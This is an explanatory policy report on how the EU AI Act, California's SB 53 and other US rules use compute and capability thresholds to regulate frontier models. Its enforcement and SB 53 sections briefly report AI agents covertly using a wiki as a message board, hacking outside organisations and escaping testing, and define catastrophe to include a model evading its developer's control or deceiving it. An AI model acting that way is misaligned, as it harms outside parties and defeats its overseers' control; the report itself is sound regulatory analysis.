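In the experiment, 30% of the people with Heron succeed, compared with 18% of those without it. The ratio is 1.7, just below the tier. The outside evaluators think more skilled users would have got more out of the model. The company has to allow for this in its safety margin, so it treats the tier as reached and adds the safeguards listed in its framework. These include filters on dangerous answers, identity checks for biologists who need fuller access, and stronger protection against theft. Testers get past the filters, the company fixes the filters, and a second assessment finds the remaining risk acceptable.

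Heron can now go on sale. The company does not need the AI Office's approval, but it must normally submit a Model Report by the release date. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check more than the scores.

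If the company had set its tier at three times the success rate instead of twice, Heron would have been well below it in the same experiment, and the company might have released the model without the extra safeguards. The AI Office could object that the tier was too high, but neither the Act nor the Code contains a number that the Office could cite.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained those powers on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act that summer postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not these powers.

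| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine providers for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it will usually hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

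The Commission could impose many of these fines without proving that a model had crossed a capability threshold. It could fine a provider for skipping an evaluation or giving a false answer, both of which are much easier to prove. It needs stronger evidence to order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, because its own evaluation must first have raised a serious and substantiated concern.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor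 models after release. She would not name the recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another under threat of a fine.

Incidents soon tested the reporting duty. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. On 11 September Regnier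 said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains that it may not, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider could argue that it has no duties for a model it never meant to release, however capable the model is.

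There are good arguments that the law applies to a model before it goes on sale. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, and the Code applies to its whole life, including the period before release. The early notification deadline would also be odd if the law applied only after a model went on sale. These arguments are stronger for a model that the company intends to release, like Heron, than for one that it plans to keep for its own research, which could be the most capable model in the world.

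The Commission also needs people who can judge the evidence. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

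The AI Office is now considering relying more on outsiders through embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its internal models, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The evaluators could see how the company tests a model and uses the results, which is hard to learn from a finished report. They might also be able to examine models that the company has no plans to release.

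On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the method. Its questions include whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how long they should stay, and when a company may delay or redact their findings.

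## How do California's SB 53 and other US rules use capability thresholds?

California's SB 53 applies to many of the same companies as the EU's AI Act but requires much less of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Every large developer must set its own capability thresholds in a published safety framework, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. Capability does not determine which developers have to comply with the law.

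### Coverage

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in the EU, the total includes fine-tuning and other later changes. But the threshold is ten times the EU's, so Heron, the hypothetical model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall under the EU's strict rules but not under SB 53.

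A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties fall on this group. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that breaks these rules.

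The revenue threshold partly protects SB 53 from becoming outdated, which is a problem for the EU's compute threshold. As training gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^26 FLOP, but those with low revenue will still be exempt from the main duties. A company that has raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything will also be exempt.

The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that used little compute, but no Californian official can. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, which also used 10^26 FLOP. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes his warning that focusing on the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. In SB 53's findings, legislators conceded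 that such models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation might then be needed. A poorly placed threshold matters less in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The statute's definition of catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

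- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition gives numbers for the severity of harm but not for its probability, so it is only partly a risk threshold. One company might consider a one-in-a-million chance of 50 deaths "material", while another might require a chance of one in a thousand, and the definition doesn't settle which is right.

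SB 53's baseline is a world without foundation models (the statute's term for general-purpose models), much like Google DeepMind's baseline. Information from a model does not count toward catastrophic risk if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Repeating information that is available only from older models might still add catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

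The second item on the list arguably excludes cyberattacks in which a criminal directs the model through each stage, because the criminal is providing human oversight. The list also omits large-scale manipulation of the public, for which the EU's Code requires a tier. Developers may set thresholds for either danger, but SB 53 does not clearly require them to.

### What developers decide for themselves

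SB 53 specifies only two of the five parts of a capability threshold: the harm and, in broad terms, the capability. The developer chooses the test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and the duty that follows.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the company applies safeguards based on the results, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from using its models internally. But the law doesn't set a minimum number of thresholds, a testing standard, or the level of any threshold, so a framework with a single vague threshold could probably comply. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires developers to define measurable tiers for four named risks and justify where they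 set each one.

Once the developer has published its framework, the law makes it binding. A large developer must:

- follow the framework and review it at least once a year
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days
- summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
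- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

The last rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which could make a violation hard to prove. Developers may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

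Suppose Heron's developer trains a successor with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now earns enough to count as large. In its framework, the company promises to filter dangerous answers if novices who use the model succeed at a laboratory task at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. In an experiment, they succeed 2.2 times as often. If the company releases the model without the filters, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. If the company had set the threshold at three times, it could release the same model without filters and break no rule.

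The company might also raise the threshold from two to three after seeing the result. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, but SB 53 gives no official the power to reject the justification. The company could apparently release the model before outsiders had read the justification, although the summary of results that it must publish with the model might give them an earlier clue.

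SB 53's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The EU's fines can be hundreds of times larger. The largest developers could easily afford SB 53's penalties, so the law relies heavily on a company's fear of looking dishonest to customers, staff and the public.

### When developers change their thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, included thresholds for persuasion, but the company dropped that category when it revised the framework in April 2025. If a large developer removed a threshold from its Californian framework today, it would have to publish the change and explain it. But a company that left persuasion out from the start would not have to explain the omission, since mass persuasion is not one of the three dangers in the definition.

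A company can also weaken the duty attached to a threshold without moving the threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its implied promise to pause. SB 53 requires a company to justify any material modification of its framework, whether it moves a threshold or changes what it will do when a model reaches one.

This works only if the promise is in the framework that a developer publishes to comply with the statute. A company's older voluntary policy may be a separate document. OpenAI, for example, has both its Preparedness Framework and its newer Frontier Governance Framework. A company with two documents could put detailed promises in the voluntary one and more cautious language in the legal one. It still couldn't legally mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk, but breaking a voluntary promise might not break the law.

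Exceptions cause a similar problem. If a framework lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model without them, the company is still following its framework when it does so. The attorney general could object only if the company had misdescribed what it was doing.

### How thresholds got into the bill

SB 53 began as a smaller bill. On 9 July 2025 its author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments to turn it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). That version required developers to describe their tests and safeguards but did not mention capability thresholds. The Assembly's privacy committee added the thresholds a week later, with Wiener's agreement.

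The committee's analysts worried that descriptions of tests might reveal too little about what the models could do. They noted that companies were already using thresholds to report on their models. Google had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The analysts also argued that outside experts could test models against the same thresholds to check the companies' reports. Experts can do this only if the thresholds are specific enough to test, and neither the July amendments nor the final law requires them to be.

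The July amendments were considerably stricter than the law Newsom signed:

| | July 2025 amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | States the thresholds, how the developer tests for them, and what it will do at each | Describes how the developer approaches thresholds and safeguards |
| Report on each new model | States whether the model has reached a threshold | Summarises assessments and their results |
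| First time a model reaches a threshold | Developer tells the attorney general | No separate report |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change coverage | Attorney general, within limits | Legislature |

Legislators made the cuts to satisfy opponents, according to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, dated 11 September. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

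The loss of the report to the attorney general may matter as much as the loss of audits, which attracted more attention. Under the July version, a developer would have had 15 days to report that a model had reached one of its thresholds for the first time, even if it never planned to release the model. OpenAI chose to announce that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A more secretive company could keep such a result from the public as long as it used the model only internally. The state might learn of it from the confidential summaries that the developer writes for the Office of Emergency Services.

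The narrower definition of an incident has a similar effect. If a model escapes its developer's control, the developer must report it only if the escape causes death or bodily injury or the event fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Keeping coverage up to date

The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. The department's mandate does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks.

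The department could recommend a coverage threshold based on capability, but is unlikely to because of the criteria it has to consider. It must look at other jurisdictions, ask for outside views, and favour definitions that are simple, that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue meet these last three criteria fairly well, while a capability test does badly on all of them, partly because outsiders usually need the developer's help to run it properly.

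So far the department has mainly collected opinions. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it invited academics, companies, open-source developers and members of the public to comment on each of the three definitions before 1 June 2026, and said it would hold information sessions on how to comment. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

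### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original version required independent audits and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state then rewrote much of it to resemble the Californian law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the definition of catastrophic risk is now identical to California's. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York also removed the audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

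New York added a dedicated office to oversee its law. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and contribute to its costs, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes a section on rulemaking. An office with rulemaking powers could eventually ask developers for more detail than California requires, but companies still set their own capability thresholds.

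Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement the other two states took out. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

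An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. If Heron's developer promised to install filters if the model doubled the success rate, the auditor could find that the company had skipped the experiment, miscounted the results or never installed the filters. These checks are valuable because a company's public summary might conceal all three failures. But the auditor would have no obvious basis for failing a company that had set its threshold at three or ten times the success rate.

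Finding auditors may be difficult too. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that does not exist. California's committee had the same concern in 2025, which is why its audits would have started only in 2030, while Illinois allows about 18 months for the profession to develop.

### Should the state choose the thresholds?

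All three states let developers choose because legislators did not think they could choose better. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 by arguing that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that disclosure will produce the information legislators need to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Politics also favoured this approach, since modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most ambitious ones failed to gain support, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

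These arguments are stronger for a first law than for a permanent one. If companies publish thresholds that nobody can compare, or quietly make them vaguer, legislators will learn little from the disclosures. The law also does little to reward caution, because a company that chooses a strict threshold may have to delay a model while a competitor with a loose threshold releases a similar one.

California's government has already moved away from leaving so much to developers. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature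 would have to turn most of these proposals into law. Independent oversight would restore part of what legislators removed in September 2025, and the baseline standards could include the first capability thresholds written by an American state.

California now has two laws that lay some of the groundwork for AI audits. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law changes SB 53, which still requires no audit.

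### Federal decisions without a published threshold

The federal government has intervened more forcefully than any state, but has disclosed much less about its reasons. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of what it calls a "de facto" licensing system, a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

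Losing its best models for almost three weeks probably cost Anthropic far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. The government has published no capability threshold that would explain the decision, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials compared test results with a fixed level, reacted to one alarming demonstration, or had concerns unrelated to capability, such as who was using the models.

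Officials may have good reasons to keep some details secret. A precise threshold for cyberattacks could reveal to hostile governments what American agencies can defend against, and the evidence may be classified. But officials could still publish the kinds of capability that concern them, the safeguards they expect and how a company can appeal, while keeping the tests confidential. Unless they do, nobody can check whether the government treats competitors equally.

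Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint the day after the executive order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), under the blueprint Congress would write the three states' approach into federal law and then override the state laws, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

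SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. The Department of Technology must also align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that suits the law's purposes.

A federal copy of SB 53 would let developers nationwide set their own capability thresholds, and it would be harder to correct than the state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 depends on legislators to update it. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, whereas Congress has struggled to pass even one law on frontier AI. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures. It also wants a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, similar to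 the one in the bill Newsom vetoed.

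## Can training compute or benchmark scores stand in for dangerous capability?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to pick out models that deserve attention, although legislators' actual concern is what those models can do. The Act also lets the Commission use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Compute still works fairly well for deciding which of the largest developers to examine, but it increasingly misses capable models that were trained with relatively little of it. Benchmark scores track ability more closely, but they mostly measure general ability, which is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

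### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers can work out compute from the size of the model and its training data, as in the calculation for Heron, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 5,300 such chips would need ten weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A training run this large has to be planned, so a developer can tell a regulator about it before training starts.

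Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips already keeps billing records, and could confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. This would be harder for the EU than for the United States, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. That estimate comes from a second study called *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). The study is one of six by outside experts that the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published to help apply the Act.

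Estimates of training compute based on model size and on chip records usually agree to within a factor of two, a difference that matters only near a threshold. Suppose a developer calculates 9 × 10^24 FLOP from model size and 2 × 10^25 from chip records. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product), which is 1.3 × 10^25, so the model would be over the EU's threshold. They would treat a tenfold gap as evidence that the developer had broken the reporting rules.

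Compute also tracks spending, so a high threshold exempts most small companies. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. A compute threshold is also hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute to escape it will usually end up with a worse model. With a benchmark threshold, the developer might be able to lower its score without making the model any less useful.

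### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because three imperfect links connect the two. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. If each link had a correlation of, for example, 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

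They propose matching each duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model and protecting it from theft. Expensive safeguards should depend on the test results, and developers should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a crude measure in a similar way. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, whether or not anyone has shown that the platforms cause harm.

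This is a good argument for models above the threshold, where a mistake means some extra testing and paperwork for the developer. It is less reassuring for dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers may have no duty to test them, in which case the more accurate second stage never happens.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better data, model designs and training methods. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP would then, three years later, take:

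10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The new model would take one twenty-seventh of the compute set as the EU's threshold and be no less capable than the old one. This result depends heavily on how fast the compute needed falls. If it fell by only half each year, the new model would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and if it fell to a fifth each year, 8 × 10^22. Erben and colleagues say that measuring the rate for the largest models is prohibitively expensive, because researchers would have to repeat enormous training runs with older methods.

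The cost falls even faster than the compute required. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the new run would cost about $260,000. Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year as the year before, which would cut the cost to roughly $105,000 after three years. Staff and failed experiments would add to that, but many universities and small companies could afford the computing.

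Whether legislators should lower the threshold depends on which models they want it to cover. If they want to cover every model that can, say, guide a novice through making a pathogen, they would have to lower it 27-fold in three years. It would then also cover many older or badly trained models that used the same amount of compute but can't do this. If they want to cover the most advanced models, they should raise it, because leading developers use efficiency gains to train even better models. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

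Erben and colleagues choose the second purpose. They think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also discuss setting it automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but developers could not be sure what the threshold would be when they finished training, and the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

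The researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate small but dangerous models individually. But a pathogen-capable model that costs $105,000 to train might attract very little notice.

Erben and colleagues also say the whole approach could fail if algorithms improve faster than developers scale up compute. In 2025 they considered this a pressing challenge but thought compute was still growing faster, although the measurements were very uncertain. They point out that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, so a threshold could be badly out of date before its next review.

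A model can also be less capable than its training compute suggests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

### Distillation and computation after training

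A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training without repeating it, so lawmakers have to decide whether the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total.

Suppose Heron writes 5 trillion tokens of text to train a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes six operations per parameter per token, while writing the text takes Heron about two:

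- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP
- writing the text: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP
- training Heron in the first place: 6 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues would generally count only the first figure, because other developers could reuse the text. They would also count the compute used to run the teacher if it produced a probability for every possible next word, tailored to that student's training. The recital to the AI Act suggests adding the second figure, since it mentions the generation of synthetic data. Even then the total is 5.9 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The student passes the threshold only if the regulator adds the compute used to train Heron itself. That rule would impose the strictest duties on the developer of every small model with a large teacher, even if the small model had learned very little from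 it.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out of the count because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main training run and developers may fine-tune the same model many times. But they cited evidence that fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main run can raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The next year, DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute after the main run, mostly to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, now recommend counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. They admit that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift toward using more compute after the main run.

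Neither count includes the computation that people spend when they use the model. Many models do better if they can reason at length or try a problem several times. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

An attacker can run each attempt to see whether it works, so 20 tries with a weaker model may be almost as effective as using a much better one. Erben and colleagues leave out the computation used for these attempts because it happens after the developer has finished and is often done by someone else. A regulator that wanted to include it would have to guess how much a future user would be willing to spend.

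### How many models are over the line?

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it could not rule out another 22. Of the 33, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) had estimates above 10^26, the threshold in SB 53. Several others, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. Epoch has since put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest public estimate for any training run.

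These numbers are much less certain than a developer's own records. Epoch AI considers Claude Opus 4's figure speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model is above California's threshold. Across Epoch's database, even estimates labelled "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and speculative ones by a factor of 30. When a company reveals too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. Those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and they are not independent evidence that compute predicts ability, because Epoch assumes this when making them.

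The number of models above the thresholds will grow quickly if the thresholds stay the same. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. The Commission's 36 evaluation staff could not examine that many closely, and most of the models would be far behind the leading ones by then.

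### Building one score from several benchmarks

The Act's legal test compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so measuring those capabilities directly seems natural. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how the Commission could combine several benchmark scores into one number and compare it with the score of a reference model that regulators consider just capable enough to qualify.

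The worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval has programming tasks.

They choose the weights by principal component analysis. A teacher with the marks of 33 pupils in four subjects could use the same method to give each pupil a single overall mark. Pupils who do well in one subject mostly do well in the others, so a single mark can preserve most of the information. The teacher first puts the subjects on a common scale by subtracting each subject's average mark and dividing by how widely its marks vary. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of subjects that spreads the pupils out as much as possible.

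For the 33 models, this one combination captured 69% of the variation in scores. The other 31% includes differences that a single score hides, such as a model being much better at programming than at science. Let M, G, L and H be a model's results on the four tests, in the order above and written as fractions. The formula is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as their reference model. It got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests, which gives:

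(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

Their table gives 0.99 because they calculated it with unrounded weights. Any model that scores at least 0.99 would count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models scored that high, including GPT-4o itself. A version of Mistral Large fell short by 0.05, and would have qualified if it had scored two percentage points higher on GPQA-diamond.

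The choice of reference model matters much more than the mathematics. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. If they had used o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. The right reference can't be determined from the analysis, and the experts leave that decision to the Commission.

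Once the tests are on a common scale, the weights give each one between 23% and 26% of the total, so a simple average would produce nearly the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest the simple average as an alternative that more people would understand. They also removed each benchmark in turn and found that about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order.

Combining these scores with Epoch's compute estimates shows how often the two proxies disagree:

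| Model | Training compute (Epoch AI) | Score (Hobbhahn and colleagues) | Over 10^25 FLOP? | Matches GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 3.11 | Probably not | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.49 | Yes | No |

o3-mini, the highest-scoring of the 33 models, was probably below the EU's compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B was well above it and scored worse than GPT-4o. These few examples were chosen because their compute and scores don't match, and the tests favour reasoning models such as o3-mini. Still, if the Commission relied on compute alone, it would presume that Llama had high-impact capabilities but not that o3-mini did. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) warned that the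 Code of Practice could prove marginal if the EU did not classify models correctly.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare training compute with benchmark scores and look for models that score surprisingly well for their reported compute. Such a model might have an efficient design or have learned from a powerful teacher model, or its developer might have under-reported the compute used to train it. Any of these would be worth knowing about.

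### When models run out of questions

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a problem researchers call saturation. In February 2025, o3-mini already scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. Stanford's AI Index (2026) reports that benchmarks are saturating and leading models have become almost indistinguishable.

Saturation limits how much progress the formula can measure. A model with perfect marks on all four tests would score 4.90, only 1.8 more than o3-mini. The gap between GPT-4o, from 2024, and o3-mini, from early 2025, is 2.1. Even OpenAI's Astra therefore could not beat o3-mini on these tests by as much as o3-mini beat GPT-4o.

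Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommend replacing saturated benchmarks. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, although the regulator could lower that maximum if some official answers were wrong. They had already proposed adding agent tests, in which models fix real software or carry out machine-learning projects. The regulator would review the benchmarks, the reference score and the test instructions every six months.

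That schedule would be demanding for the Commission, which has not yet changed the single number in Article 51. Each new set of tests would need new weights, and regulators would have to rerun the reference model. Training a large model typically takes two to six months, so a provider could begin under one set of tests and finish under another.

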